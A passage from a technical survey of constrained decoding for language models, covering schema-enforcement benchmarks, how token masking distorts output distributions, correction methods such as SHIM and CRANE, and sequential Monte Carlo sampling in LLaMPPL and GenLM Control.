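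A service can only enforce the parts of JSON Schema that its checker supports. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) collected 9,558 real schemas and tested four open-source engines and the services of OpenAI and Google. It recorded how many schemas each system accepted, and for how many it then produced valid output. The table shows the results for simple function calls and for schemas from GitHub with 100 to 500 fields.

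| System | Function calls accepted | Function calls valid | Large schemas accepted | Large schemas valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model without masking | 100% | 90% | 100% | 13% |
| Guidance | 98% | 96% | 60% | 41% |
| llama.cpp | 98% | 95% | 61% | 39% |
| XGrammar | 100% | 93% | 69% | 28% |
| Outlines | 99% | 95% | 47% | 3% |
| OpenAI | 89% | 89% | 9% | 9% |
| Gemini | 86% | 86% | under 1% | under 1% |

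The open engines all ran a very small model, Llama 3.2 1B, while the services ran their own models, so the two groups are not directly comparable. Still, the providers were clearly cautious. OpenAI's service rejected 91% of the large schemas, but every output it produced for the rest was valid. Across the collections with published results, between 92% and 100% of the schemas it accepted led to valid output. These results date from early 2025, and the providers may support many more schemas now.

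The open engines accepted more schemas and failed more often afterwards. Outlines mostly failed by exceeding the test's 40-second limit. Some common features took it longer than that, up to 10 minutes. XGrammar was often too permissive. Geng and colleagues also ran the official JSON Schema test suite, and XGrammar allowed invalid output at least once in 38 of its 45 feature categories. Guidance did so in only one category, but it failed to process at least one schema in 25. A developer would usually prefer an error message to a mask that silently ignores part of the schema. Guidance did best overall, although most of the researchers worked at Microsoft and released the benchmark through the Guidance project.

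Even with a correct mask, the output can be invalid, because the mask guarantees only that the text so far can still become valid. If the reply reaches its length limit too early, the developer gets an incomplete JSON object. Some methods for estimating future validity take this limit into account. A refusal in ordinary prose would also violate the schema, so a service that lets its model decline requests needs an exception for refusals. And a valid object can still contain wrong values, such as an incorrect birth year for Chomsky. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) therefore argues that tests should score the accuracy of the values as well as compliance with the schema.

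### How masking distorts the distribution

At each step, masking preserves the ratios between the probabilities of the permitted tokens. It does not preserve the ratios between the probabilities of whole texts, because a permitted token can lead to a point where most of the likely continuations break a rule.

Lew and colleagues asked a model to continue "The Fed says" using only words of five letters or fewer. With masking, one continuation ran "the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg..." and stopped there. The model was evidently about to write "mortgage", and the checker permitted its first token, "mortg", because it has exactly five letters. Every token that continued the word was then forbidden, so the model had to end it unnaturally. A writer who knew the rule would have avoided "mortgage" from the start. Other attempts ran into trouble after "infl" and "meet", presumably on the way to "inflation"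 and "meetings". All these texts obey the rule literally, but the model would almost never have written them by itself.

The size of the distortion follows from the formula for masking. Multiplying the masked probabilities over all the steps gives, for a valid text $x$,

$$q(x) = \frac{p(x)}{M_1 M_2 \cdots M_n}, \qquad \text{whereas} \qquad g(x) = \frac{p(x)}{Z}$$

Masking divides each text's probability by the product of the allowed tokens' total probability at each step, rather than by the constant $Z$. Masking therefore favours texts for which the mask removed a lot of probability, because their product is small.

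In an example from *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a model writes strings of five bits, and all 32 strings are equally likely. The rule requires a string that starts with 0 to continue with only 0s, and allows any string that starts with 1. The 17 valid strings are therefore 00000 and the 16 that start with 1, and each has a probability of 1/17 under the target distribution.

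With masking, both first bits are permitted, so the model starts with 0 half the time. After a 0, the mask removes the 1 at each of the four remaining steps, so the string always becomes 00000 and appears half the time rather than 1 time in 17. In the formula, $M_1$ is 1 and the other four factors are 1/2, so masking divides the original probability of 1/32 by 1/16. The other 16 strings split the remaining half equally, at 1/32 each.

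Masking hardly changes anything if the model already puts nearly all of its probability on permitted tokens, because every $M_t$ is then close to 1. This is probably usual when a strong model writes JSON that the prompt has asked for. The distortion is likely to be much worse for rules that the model tends to break, such as a limit on word length.

### Correcting the bias with the parser's own state

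To sample from the target distribution one token at a time, a program would have to multiply each permitted token's probability by the probability that the model, continuing without constraints after that token, would produce a valid text. In the five-bit example, this second probability is 1/16 if the first bit is 0 and 1 if it is 1. The model gives both values equal probability, so multiplying and rescaling gives 1/17 and 16/17, which match the target distribution exactly.

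Nobody can compute this number exactly for real models, so Özgü and colleagues estimate it. Their method, SHIM, uses information that the masking software has already computed, namely the parser state, the partly finished grammar symbol and the candidate token. For each grammar, they generated 1,000 texts with the model without a mask and recorded which ones were valid. They then fitted either a logistic regression or a small neural network to predict validity from the state and the token. SHIM only reweights tokens that the mask permits, so it preserves masking's guarantee.

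They tested it with Mistral 7B on 14 grammars for logical formulas and measured each method's KL divergence from the target. The logistic regression came closer to the target than plain masking on 12 of the 14 grammars and lowered the average divergence from about 0.16 to 0.04. It took an average of 2.5 seconds per text, compared with 3.0 for plain masking, probably because the corrected texts were shorter. ASAp, a grammar-aligned decoding method that learns from its own earlier samples, took 16.6 seconds and was further from the target than SHIM on every grammar.

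The results were less clear for database queries. Özgü and colleagues tested only four, and on the only one that combined two tables, plain masking was closer to the target, with a divergence of 0.25 against 0.38 for the logistic regression. They also measured divergence only on valid texts that the model had written without a mask. A text like the "mortg" example would rarely appear in that set, so the measurement could miss some of the worst distortions.

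SHIM must be trained separately for each grammar and each model. Training takes at most five minutes, so it is practical for a company that uses the same format thousands of times, but it makes little sense for a rule that someone needs only once.

### Does forcing a format make answers worse?

A distorted distribution matters most if it leads to worse answers. In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) reported that models reasoned worse when they had to answer in a fixed format. They tested five models on school mathematics problems (the GSM8K benchmark), joining the last letters of several words, and tracking objects that people swap. The models answered in prose, in a format requested in the prompt, or in JSON mode. In another version, the model answered in prose first and then converted the answer. The researchers also varied the wording of each prompt.

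Some of the drops were large. GPT-3.5 Turbo solved 76.0% of the mathematics problems when it answered in prose and 74.7% when the prompt asked for JSON without prescribing the fields, but only 49.3% when the prompt prescribed them. Claude 3 Haiku fell from 86.5% in prose to 23.4% with prescribed fields.

However, these figures come from prompts that asked for a format, without any masking. Claude 3 Haiku also made parsing errors in about 60% of its JSON responses on this task, and masking would have prevented many of these. (That can't explain the result for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which made almost no such errors.)

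The JSON mode results had a different problem. When GPT-3.5 Turbo had to join letters, it always put the answer before the reasoning. A model that writes its answer first can't use reasoning that comes later, so the comparison was really between answering with and without reasoning first. A schema that puts the reasoning field first would avoid this.

Tam and colleagues later tested GPT-4o mini with OpenAI's schema mode as well, and the picture changed:

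| Task | Prose | JSON requested in the prompt | JSON mode | Schema mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 94.6% | 87.2% | 87.0% | 91.7% |
| Swapped objects | 82.9% | 81.5% | 76.4% | 81.8% |
| Last letters | 83.1% | 84.7% | 76.0% | 86.1% |

On all three tasks, schema mode, the strictest of the four, did better than merely asking for JSON. It did slightly worse than prose on two tasks and better on the third. Most of these differences are small compared with the variation between prompts, which was often several percentage points.

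In a published reply, Will Kurt of .txt, the company that develops Outlines, blamed the declines on inadequate prompts, missing context and badly designed schemas, according to Geng and colleagues. They then repeated the three tasks with Kurt's prompts and Llama 3.1 8B, using JSON with a reasoning field followed by an answer field. Compared with no masking, Guidance raised the model's score from 80.1% to 83.8% on mathematics, from 52.6% to 55.9% on swapped objects and from 50.7% to 54.0% on last letters. The other three engines brought smaller gains on most tasks, and none lowered a score.

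Kurt and most of Geng and colleagues had a stake in this result, and they tested only one model on these tasks. But users rarely choose between masking and prose. If another program needs JSON, they choose between asking for it and enforcing it, and the two sides' numbers on that question agree fairly well. Enforcing the format did no harm once the model had room to reason. Asking for a format may still reduce accuracy somewhat compared with prose, particularly in older models.

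Masking can also improve accuracy because it prevents malformed answers, which are useless. Li and colleagues tested this with very small models on a task where the JSON output had to match the correct object exactly. Llama 3.2 1B succeeded in 55.6% of cases without a mask, 56.6% with a mask that enforced valid JSON, and 68.7% with a mask that enforced the specific schema. Tam and colleagues found that JSON mode often helped with classification, where the model only has to pick one of several labels. They suggest that restricting the possible answers prevents mistakes in choosing one.

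### Leaving the reasoning free

Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *CRANE*, give a theoretical explanation of why a narrow format can hurt. If the only valid outputs are "yes" and "no", the model has to decide in a single step, and a model with a fixed number of layers can do only a limited amount of sequential work in one step. For example, under a standard conjecture about computational complexity, no such model can decide in one step, for inputs of every size, whether one point on a map of one-way roads can be reached from another. A suitable model can solve this problem if it writes out intermediate steps first, because each new token lets it continue from the results so far.

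The proof covers only grammars with a finite number of valid outputs. It concerns what models can do in principle, so it can't be used to predict how much accuracy a particular model will lose. But it suggests that allowing free text before the part that has to follow the grammar could help.

CRANE does this by switching the mask on and off. The prompt tells the model to put its formulas between the markers `<<` and `>>`. The model writes freely until the opening marker appears, then the mask applies until the closing marker, and after that the model is free again. Banerjee and colleagues tested nine models on mathematics problems whose answers are formulas. Four of the models are shown here:

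| Model | Masked throughout | Free reasoning, no mask | CRANE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 29% | 29% | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26% | 30% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 13% | 21% | 31% |
| QwQ-32B | 38% | 43% | 46% |

CRANE scored 3 to 18 percentage points higher than masking the whole output, and 2 to 10 points higher than reasoning without a mask. Any one of the smallest gains could be due to chance, but all nine models improved. The drawback is longer output. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 159 tokens per problem with CRANE, compared with 27 when the whole output was masked.

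Letting the model reason without a mask also weakens the guarantee. With CRANE, 88% to 100% of the formulas were valid, depending on the model, slightly less for most models than with a mask throughout. A model might never write the opening marker, for example, or might reach the limit of 600 tokens before finishing. A service can avoid the first problem by inserting the marker itself once the reasoning ends. Many current models already reason before they answer, so masking only the final answer is a natural choice for them.

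On a second test, translating English statements into formal logic, masking throughout did better than free reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B scored 39.4% with the mask and 32.0% without it, while CRANE reached 46.3%. The grammar for this test allowed comments, so the model could reason even under the mask. This fits the explanation that masking lowers accuracy mainly by leaving the model no room to reason.

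### Training the model under the mask

Letting the model reason doesn't help if it still puts most of its probability on tokens that the grammar forbids. *GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model about to call something a "great" or "huge" success. If the grammar permits neither word, the model may choose "real", the most likely permitted token, and then continue with "disaster", producing valid output that means the opposite of what it should.

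One remedy is to train the model with the mask on. For each input, the model randomly samples three valid outputs, and a search for highly probable outputs adds a fourth. A frozen copy of the original model, running without the mask, then scores each output on how probable it is given the input and on how well the copy could reconstruct the input from it. The second score penalises vague answers that would fit almost any input. Training makes outputs with above-average scores more likely, and it requires only inputs, without correct answers.

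Tuccio and colleagues trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on three tasks: translating English into a written notation for sign language, classifying scientific abstracts, and finding names in news text. On a 100-point scale, the trained models scored an average of 9.8 points higher than the same models without this training, under the same mask. The 1B model's translation score rose from 34.2 to 57.0, while the 8B model's score for finding names rose only from 75.2 to 78.7. When they trained the 8B model using only the score for reconstructing the input, instead of both training scores, its score for finding names fell to 59.7.

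All these comparisons are between masked models, so they do not show how much the mask lowered quality. The method also changes the model, so its output no longer follows the original model's target distribution. That is fine for someone who only wants better answers, but each new grammar requires another round of training. Extra computation during generation can sometimes work as well as training. For the 8B model, keeping the three most promising partial outputs at each step raised the score for finding names to 85.7 without training. On classifying abstracts, the 1B model scored 44.2 when the researchers drew ten outputs and weighted them to correct for the mask, compared with 40.0 after training.

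## The LLaMPPL proposal of 2023 to sample under constraints with particles

Token masking guarantees valid text but draws it from the wrong distribution. In a short paper at a 2023 workshop of ICML, a machine learning conference, Lew and colleagues proposed a way to correct the distribution while keeping the guarantee. Prompts and fine-tuning do not control models reliably, so Lew's group wanted users to write each task as a probabilistic program, which makes random choices and states conditions on them. Such a program defines a distribution over texts, which general-purpose software can then sample from.

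Lew and colleagues adapted sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) to language models and released LLaMPPL, a Python library, to run it. The algorithm extends many partial texts in parallel, weights them, and replaces the less promising ones with copies of the promising ones. Statisticians already used SMC for problems where evidence arrives gradually, such as tracking an epidemic.

### A rule as a short program

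A program in *LLaMPPL* describes how to extend one text by one step, and the library repeats the step until the text ends. Programs mainly use three commands:

- `sample` draws a value from a distribution, usually the next token from the model.
- `condition` requires a statement to be true, for example that a word has at most five letters.
- `observe` requires a draw from a distribution to have a particular value. It has the same meaning as sampling a value and then conditioning on a match, but it takes much less computation.

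A program for the rule against words longer than five letters needs only a few lines. It stores the prompt and the text so far. At each step, it samples a token from the model, works out which words the token extends or begins, and conditions on each having at most five letters. Then it appends the token and stops if the token is the end marker. The program does not specify how to find texts that satisfy the rule.

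Running this program and discarding every run in which a condition failed would be rejection sampling with a prefix checker, which wastes the discarded runs. To avoid this, the user can give `sample` a proposal, a different distribution to draw the token from. A natural proposal for this rule is the model's distribution with the tokens that make a word too long masked out. The library corrects for the proposal with weights, so the proposal affects how well the sampling works but not which distribution the program defines.

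The library's documentation has a similar example, in which a Llama model must continue "The weather today is expected to be" without using the letter "e". One of the five continuations is "sunny and cool". Another gives the temperature in Chicago as "34° (81°F)", which obeys the rule although the two temperatures don't match. The original program converts each token to lower case before looking for the letter. The example in the current version does not, so it would allow "East".

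### The distribution that a program defines

Lew and colleagues describe these programs mathematically as Feynman-Kac models, a construction from probability theory. A Feynman-Kac model has a start state $s_0$, here the empty text, and two functions for each step. The extension step $E_t(s_t \mid s_{t-1})$ is the probability of moving from one partial text to the next. The potential $G_t(s_{t-1}, s_t)$ is a non-negative score for that move. (Lew and colleagues write $M$ for the extension step, but $M_t$ already stands for the share of the model's probability on permitted tokens.) Together, they define a distribution over sequences of partial texts:

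$$P(s_1, \dots, s_T) = \frac{1}{Z} \prod_{t=1}^{T} E_t(s_t \mid s_{t-1})\, G_t(s_{t-1}, s_t)$$

If the extension step draws the next token from the model and the potential is a prefix checker that returns 0 or 1, then $P$ is the target distribution and $Z$ is the acceptance rate.

Only the product of $E_t$ and $G_t$ matters for $P$, so there is more than one way to write the same target. Suppose the extension step draws from the masked distribution instead. Each permitted token then has probability $p(x_t \mid x_{<t})/M_t$, which is too high by a factor of $1/M_t$. Setting the potential to $M_t$ cancels this factor:

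$$\frac{p(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{M_t} \times M_t = p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

A token's importance weight is its probability under the target divided by its probability under the proposal. With masking, this ratio is $M_t$, the permitted probability mass at step $t$, for every permitted token. The weight of a whole text is the product $M_1 M_2 \cdots M_n$, which cancels masking's incorrect division by the same product.

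The example program in GenLM's *LLaMPPL*, the current version of the library, updates the weight on a separate line. Before drawing a token, the program observes that the next token is not forbidden. The model assigns this event probability $M_t$, so the command multiplies the text's weight by $M_t$. The program then draws from the permitted tokens.

The weights also penalize texts like the earlier "mortg" example. When the model gives almost all of its probability to forbidden continuations, $M_t$ is tiny and the text's weight drops sharply.

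The five-bit example from Özgü and colleagues, in which masking produces 00000 half the time instead of 1 time in 17, shows the correction in full. With weights, a string that starts with 1 keeps a weight of 1 throughout, since the mask never removes anything. A string that starts with 0 has its weight halved at each of steps 2 to 5, because the mask removes the 1, and it ends with a weight of 1/16. Each kind of string appears half the time, so the weighted share of 00000 is

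$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{1}{16}}{\tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{1}{16} + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 1} = \frac{1}{17}$$

The denominator, 17/32, is the average weight. It is also the acceptance rate, since 17 of the 32 strings are valid. The average weight therefore estimates $Z$ as a by-product of sampling.

### Extending, weighting and resampling

SMC starts with $N$ copies of the empty text, each with a weight of 1. These weighted partial texts are the particles. The algorithm then repeats three steps:

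1. Extend every unfinished particle with a token drawn from the proposal.
2. Multiply each particle's weight by the importance weight for that step, or by zero if the particle has broken a rule.
3. If the weights have become too uneven, resample. Draw $N$ particles from the current ones, with replacement and in proportion to their weights, and give each the average weight.

When every particle has ended, the user draws one with probability proportional to its weight. Picking the particle with the highest weight instead would be a mistake. In the five-bit example, a string that starts with 1 always has a higher weight than 00000, so 00000 would almost never appear.

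Without the third step, the algorithm is importance sampling done token by token, which works badly for long texts because each weight is a product of many factors. Suppose the model puts 99% of its probability on permitted tokens at each step for one particle and 95% for another. After 100 tokens, the first particle has a weight of about 0.37 and the second about 0.006, a ratio of 62. With many particles, one or two usually end up with nearly all the weight, and the computation on the others is wasted. Statisticians call this weight degeneracy. *Elements of Sequential Monte Carlo* (2019), a tutorial, describes SMC as essentially this kind of importance sampling combined with resampling.

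The usual measure of unevenness is the effective sample size:

$$\mathrm{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

As *A critical analysis of resampling strategies for the regularized particle filter* (2017) explains, this equals $N$ when all the weights are equal and 1 when a single particle has all the weight. For the five-bit example with four particles, two of which start with 0, it falls as follows:

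| After step | Weight of each particle starting with 0 | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 1/8 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 1/16 | 2.2 |

By default, the library's standard version of SMC resamples when the effective sample size falls below half the number of particles, so it would not resample in this run. With a threshold of three, it would resample after step 3. The two particles starting with 0 together have one fifth of the total weight at that point, so each of the four draws has a 0.2 probability of picking one of them. With probability 0.41, none of the new particles starts with 0, and the run can no longer produce 00000.

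Resampling does not favour either kind of string on average, but it adds randomness and reduces variety. *A review of sequential Monte Carlo methods for real-time disease modeling* (2024) therefore recommends resampling only when the weights show degeneracy, rather than at every step. The review also notes that independent draws are the weakest of the common resampling methods. The others coordinate the draws so that the number of copies of each particle stays closer to its share of the weight.

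A particle that has written "mortg" can only continue badly, so resampling will probably replace it with a copy of a better one. The copy shares the original's text so far but can continue differently. Resampling thus directs later computation to texts that still have good continuations, which weighting alone cannot do.

### Avoiding duplicate particles

Copying particles works especially poorly with language models. A model often puts nearly all its probability on one next token, so two copies of a particle are likely to continue identically for some time, making the second redundant. Lew and colleagues therefore designed SMC steering, a variant that resamples without replacement.

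SMC steering draws $K$ continuations of every unfinished particle, which gives up to $NK$ candidates, and then keeps $N$ of them. It finds a number $c$ for which the values $\min(1, c\,w_i)$ add up to $N$, where $w_i$ is the weight of candidate $i$, and keeps candidate $i$ with probability $\min(1, c\,w_i)$. It therefore always keeps candidates with a weight of at least $1/c$, and leaves their weights unchanged. Any other candidate it keeps gets the weight $1/c$.

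For example, suppose the algorithm must choose two of four candidates with weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.05. Then $c$ is 2.5. The first candidate always survives and keeps its weight of 0.6. The second survives with probability 0.5, the third with 0.375 and the fourth with 0.125, and whichever survives gets a weight of 0.4. Each candidate's average weight after the choice equals its original weight. For the second candidate, this average is $0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.2$. Ordinary resampling would pick the first candidate twice with probability 0.36.

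SMC steering can't pick the same candidate twice, but near-duplicates still occur. The weather example used five particles and three continuations of each. Two of the five results were Chicago forecasts that differed only in wind speed, 5 mph in one and 2–9 mph in the other. They probably came from the same particle. The texts from one run are therefore not independent samples, and a user who needs independent texts has to run the algorithm once for each.

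The library also avoids repeating computation. Particles share their prompt and often much of their text, so the library stores the model's intermediate results for a prefix and reuses them for every particle that begins with it. When each step is a single token, drawing several continuations of a particle takes little extra compute, because they all come from the same next-token distribution. The model then processes only the $N$ particles that are kept.

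### How this differs from beam search

Beam search, an older algorithm, also maintains several partial texts. At each step, it keeps their most probable continuations. Lew and colleagues say that SMC steering takes about as much computation as beam search, and the two look similar when $K$ is greater than one.

However, beam search is meant to find the single most probable text, while SMC is meant to produce each valid text as often as the target distribution requires. The most probable text may be unrepresentative. Every additional token multiplies a text's probability by a number no greater than one, so beam search tends to favour short texts. Suppose a model answers a question with just "No." 5% of the time and otherwise writes one of thousands of longer answers, none with a probability above 0.1%. A beam search wide enough to find "No." would return it every time, whereas sampling would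 return it 5% of the time.

Someone who wants one highly probable output, such as a translation, may still prefer beam search. But under a constraint, beam search with a mask ranks texts by their probability so far, which does not show whether they are about to get stuck. SMC cannot detect this either when the model writes "mortg", but it can drop the particle a step later, when the total probability of the permitted tokens collapses.

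### Filling gaps in a fixed text

The same commands can express tasks that masking handles badly or not at all. In infilling, the model has to fill the gaps between fixed passages, but a model that writes from left to right can't take the later passages into account. The program by Lew and colleagues samples some tokens for the first gap, uses `observe` on each token of the fixed passage that follows, and moves on to the next gap.

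For example, given the template "She opened the ___ and let the dog out", a model might assign equal probability to "door" and "letter" in the gap, but give the rest of the sentence a probability of 0.002 after "door" and 0.00001 after "letter". The program multiplies each particle's weight by the corresponding probability, so the particle with "door" ends up with 200 times the weight of the other.

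This example also shows why `observe` matters. With `condition`, the program would have to sample the ending and then check that it matched the template word for word. Only one in 500 of the particles that had chosen "door" would pass. Both versions define the same distribution, but the one with `condition` would need thousands of particles to get a usable result.

The weights still change only when the program reaches a fixed passage. While the model fills a gap, nothing guides it towards words that fit what comes next, so filling a long gap well takes luck or a better proposal.

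### Intersecting prompts and combining models

Another program by Lew and colleagues performs what they call prompt intersection, which samples texts that are likely under two prompts at once. Its target is proportional to $p_1(x)\,p_2(x)$, the product of the text's probabilities under the two prompts. The program samples each token as a continuation of the first prompt and then observes the same token as a continuation of the second. This constraint is soft because a text that is unlikely under one prompt gets a low weight rather than zero.

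A simpler method would multiply the two next-token distributions at every step, rescale the result to sum to one, and sample from it. This makes the same kind of error as token masking. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this error in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, using GPT-2 and the prompts "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is". They generated 200 completions and scored each by both methods. The step-by-step method gave too much probability to "a great guy." and too little to "Carl Sagan."

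The rescaling explains this. Suppose both prompts give "Sagan" a probability of 0.9 after "Carl". The product is 0.81, so rescaling changes little. Now suppose both prompts spread their probability evenly over the same 100 words after "a". Each product is 0.0001 and they total only 0.01, so rescaling multiplies each by 100. The step-by-step method therefore fails to penalise a vague text for being one of many equally vague alternatives. SMC can still use the rescaled distribution as its proposal, provided it multiplies the weight by the total before rescaling, which is 0.81 or 0.01 in these cases.

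Chan and colleagues then compared each set of scores with GPT-2's probabilities under a third prompt, "My favorite physicist and author is". The correlation was 0.958 for the product over whole texts and 0.090 for the step-by-step method. The difference is large, but it comes from one pair of prompts and one small, old model.

Their main experiments extended prompt intersection by combining different models as well as different prompts, and by using alternatives to the product of the probabilities, such as the minimum, average and maximum. Models with different vocabularies can't share tokens, so in those cases the algorithm worked with single bytes.

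The experiments tested pairs of prompts with ten particles on five tasks: sorting words, writing database queries, producing JSON, school mathematics and multiple-choice questions. The table shows accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Task | First prompt | Second prompt | Minimum | Product | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 37.1% | 35.9% | 43.2% | 41.2% | 37.5% |
| Database queries | 36.8% | 36.9% | 42.4% | 41.9% | 39.3% |
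| JSON | 83.3% | 86.1% | 89.7% | 88.9% | 86.9% |
| Mathematics | 72.1% | 73.6% | 76.5% | 78.1% | 73.4% |
| Multiple choice | 45.5% | 58.3% | 57.2% | 54.5% | 49.7% |

The minimum and the product favour answers that are likely under both prompts, which helps if the prompts lead to different mistakes. The other two models, Qwen2.5 7B and Phi-4, benefited less consistently. Across all three models and five tasks, the minimum scored higher than the better prompt alone in 9 of 15 cases, but it scored lower on multiple choice with every model. On mathematics, Qwen2.5 scored 84.8% with its better prompt and 79.1% with the minimum. A user who already knows which prompt is better may therefore gain nothing from combining them.

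These comparisons don't isolate what SMC contributes, since combining prompts could help even without weights. On sorting words with Phi-4, SMC raised the step-by-step method's score from 26.6% to 29.0% with the minimum and from 26.2% to 28.5% with the product. These gains are about as large as the margins of error, so SMC probably helped, but it is unclear by how much.

SMC was also slow. A JSON output took Llama 0.33 seconds with ordinary generation, 1.93 with the step-by-step method, 4.62 with ten particles and 19.54 with 75. Working with bytes took 76 to 155 seconds per output with ten particles, which is too slow for most uses unless the software becomes much faster.

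### What more particles promise

SMC is consistent, meaning the distribution of its output approaches the target as the number of particles grows. Chan and colleagues note that the output is biased for any finite number of particles. But the estimate of $Z$ is unbiased even with one particle, so its average over many runs approaches the true value.

The five-bit example is small enough to calculate the bias exactly. The table shows how often the algorithm returns 00000 if it never resamples and draws the final string in proportion to the weights.

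| Particles | Probability of returning 00000 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% |
| 2 | 27.9% |
| 4 | 12.9% |
| 10 | 7.2% |
| 100 | 6.0% |
| Target | 5.9% |

With one particle, the algorithm is just token masking, because a weight has no effect without others to compare it with. Four particles remove most of the error, but 00000 still appears more than twice as often as it should. This happens because sometimes all the particles start with 0, and the algorithm then has to return 00000 however low their weights are.

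Results with real models are less reassuring. Chan and colleagues averaged the probabilities from two prompts, knowing that the correct accuracy would be the average of the two prompts' accuracies. For Phi-4 on mathematics, the prompts scored 15.4% and 5.3%, so the combination should have scored about 10.4%. With ten particles, it scored 3.9%. For Llama on database queries, the combination scored 39.3% instead of the correct 36.9%. Chan and colleagues found that the accuracy moves towards the correct value as the number of particles increases, so the likely explanation is bias from using too few particles. The number needed depends heavily on the model, the rule and the proposal.

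Any output is valid regardless of the number of particles, because the algorithm gives a particle that breaks a rule a weight of zero and never returns it. With a poor proposal, however, every particle may break a rule, and then the run returns nothing.

Consistency also requires a proposal that can produce every text the target allows. If a faulty mask blocks a token that the rule permits, as happens in some tools, texts with that token never appear, however many particles the user runs. If a rule can't be checked until the text ends, all the particles have equal weights until then, so resampling earlier gains nothing. The algorithm then generates $N$ complete drafts, much as rejection sampling would.

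### The evidence in 2023 and since

The paper by Lew and colleagues supports its proposal mostly with mathematics and sample texts. Its examples show that a short program can express each of several quite different tasks. It does not benchmark SMC steering against masking, prompting or rejection sampling, so it could not show that better sampling leads to better answers.

The paper makes one quantitative comparison, between two proposals for the same task, using the average of $\log \hat{Z}$ over several runs, where $\hat{Z}$ is the estimate of $Z$. This is a clever choice because nobody can compute the true distance from the target for a real model. The average is never higher than $\log Z$, and the gap is at least as large as the KL divergence between the algorithm's output and the target. Since $\log Z$ is the same for both proposals, a higher average means a smaller upper bound on the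 divergence.

In the five-bit example, $\log Z$ is −0.63. With one particle, $\log \hat{Z}$ is 0 half the time and −2.77 half the time, so it averages −1.39. The gap of 0.75 nats equals the KL divergence of token masking from the target. With four particles, the average rises to −0.78.

A better proposal brings the sampler closer to the target, as adding particles does, and the paper's comparison supports using a better proposal. But a sampler can be close to the target and still not be useful if the model is poor at the task. Chan and colleagues later tested whether closer sampling goes with higher accuracy. A higher $\log \hat{Z}$ mostly went with higher accuracy when they combined prompts using the minimum or the product, but the correlations were weak and mostly negative when they used the average or the maximum.

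In a follow-up talk, *Effective Sequential Monte Carlo for Language Model Probabilistic Programs*, Lew, Zhi-Xuan, Grand and colleagues (2024) reported preliminary experiments in which three example programs outperformed leading language models and existing constraint methods on several tasks. They also identified the two main design problems that the library leaves to its users, choosing the proposal and choosing how to score unfinished texts. A program can be correct in the limit even if the user makes both choices badly, so mistakes are hard to notice.

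GenLM still describes the library as a research prototype in version 0.2.3, published in April 2026. The library's example for the five-letter rule now produces political news such as "she is set to make her first trip to the U.N. today", without cutting any words short. Larger tests came with GenLM Control, a system built on the library.

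## GenLM Control tested on code, database queries, planning goals and molecules

Checking whether a Python program crashes usually requires running it. A mask would need this check for every candidate token, and running 128,000 versions of a program before choosing each token is impractical. GenLM Control, a library that Loula and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025, handles such rules by using a mask for quick checks and particle weights for slow ones. Loula's team compared it with six alternatives on four tasks, providing the kind of benchmark results that the LLaMPPL proposal had lacked.

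### Cheap and expensive checks

In GenLM Control, every rule is a potential that scores a text or prefix, and the user divides the potentials by speed. Fast ones, such as grammars and regular expressions, go into the proposal, so the program draws each token from a masked distribution. Slow ones, such as running code or simulating a robot, apply only to tokens already drawn, so each check needs at most one call per particle at each step.

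The database task shows how the two kinds of check work together. Suppose a database has a `singer` table with a column `singer_id` and a `concert` table with a column `concert_id`. The grammar includes these names, so the mask blocks a query for `song_id`, which doesn't exist. But it permits `SELECT singer_id FROM concert`, which looks for a column in the wrong table. SQL puts the column before the table, so the mistake appears only once the model has named the table. The slower checker then gives the query a score of zero.

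After each step, the algorithm updates a particle's weight as follows:

$$w_t = w_{t-1} \times M_t \times \frac{\Phi_{\text{exp}}(x_{\le t})}{\Phi_{\text{exp}}(x_{<t})}$$

As before, $M_t$ is the share of the model's probability on permitted tokens, and it corrects the bias of masking. $\Phi_{\text{exp}}$ is the product of the expensive potentials. For a hard constraint, the fraction is 1 while the prefix passes and 0 once it fails. Scores can also be graded, so if a prefix's score rises from 0.5 to 0.8, its weight grows by a factor of 1.6.

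Over a whole text, the prefix scores cancel, leaving only the score of the finished text. They therefore affect which particles survive, but not the distribution the algorithm approaches as the number of particles grows. This holds only if the checker never gives zero to a prefix that could still become valid.

Users don't have to write much code. In the examples that GenLM publishes with version 0.3.0, users choose a model, supply a regular expression or a JSON Schema, and set the number of particles. One schema specifies a book's title, genre and a page count between 1 and 2,000. With two particles, a small Llama model returns *The Lord of the Rings* and *The Great Gatsby*, each with about half the weight.

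### Resampling after each line of code

SMC normally compares particles that have the same number of tokens. This works poorly for programs, because Python can't run half a statement. The data-science checker drops any unfinished statement at the end of a program and runs the rest, so its result doesn't change until the model completes that statement.

Suppose that after 20 tokens, one particle has finished two short lines that both ran, and another is halfway through a long first line that will crash. The checker has found no fault in either, so they have equal weights. If a third particle then crashes, resampling is as likely to replace it with the untested program as with the tested one.

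For this task, Loula and colleagues made each step a line instead of a token. The algorithm updates the weights and resamples only after every particle has completed its next line, however many tokens that takes. By then, all the particles have been through the same number of checks, and each copy comes from a program that has just run without an error. The argument is convincing, but they did not publish a comparison of line and token steps, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

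### The four tasks

| Task | Model | Cheap check | Expensive check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning goals | Llama 3.1 8B | Grammar of the planning language | Does a known correct plan achieve the stated goal? |
| Molecules | Llama 3.1 8B | Grammar of the chemical notation | Are the atoms' bonds chemically possible? |
| Data-science code | Llama 3 70B | None | Does the code run without an error? |
| Database queries | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | SQL grammar with the database's own names | Does each column belong to its table? |

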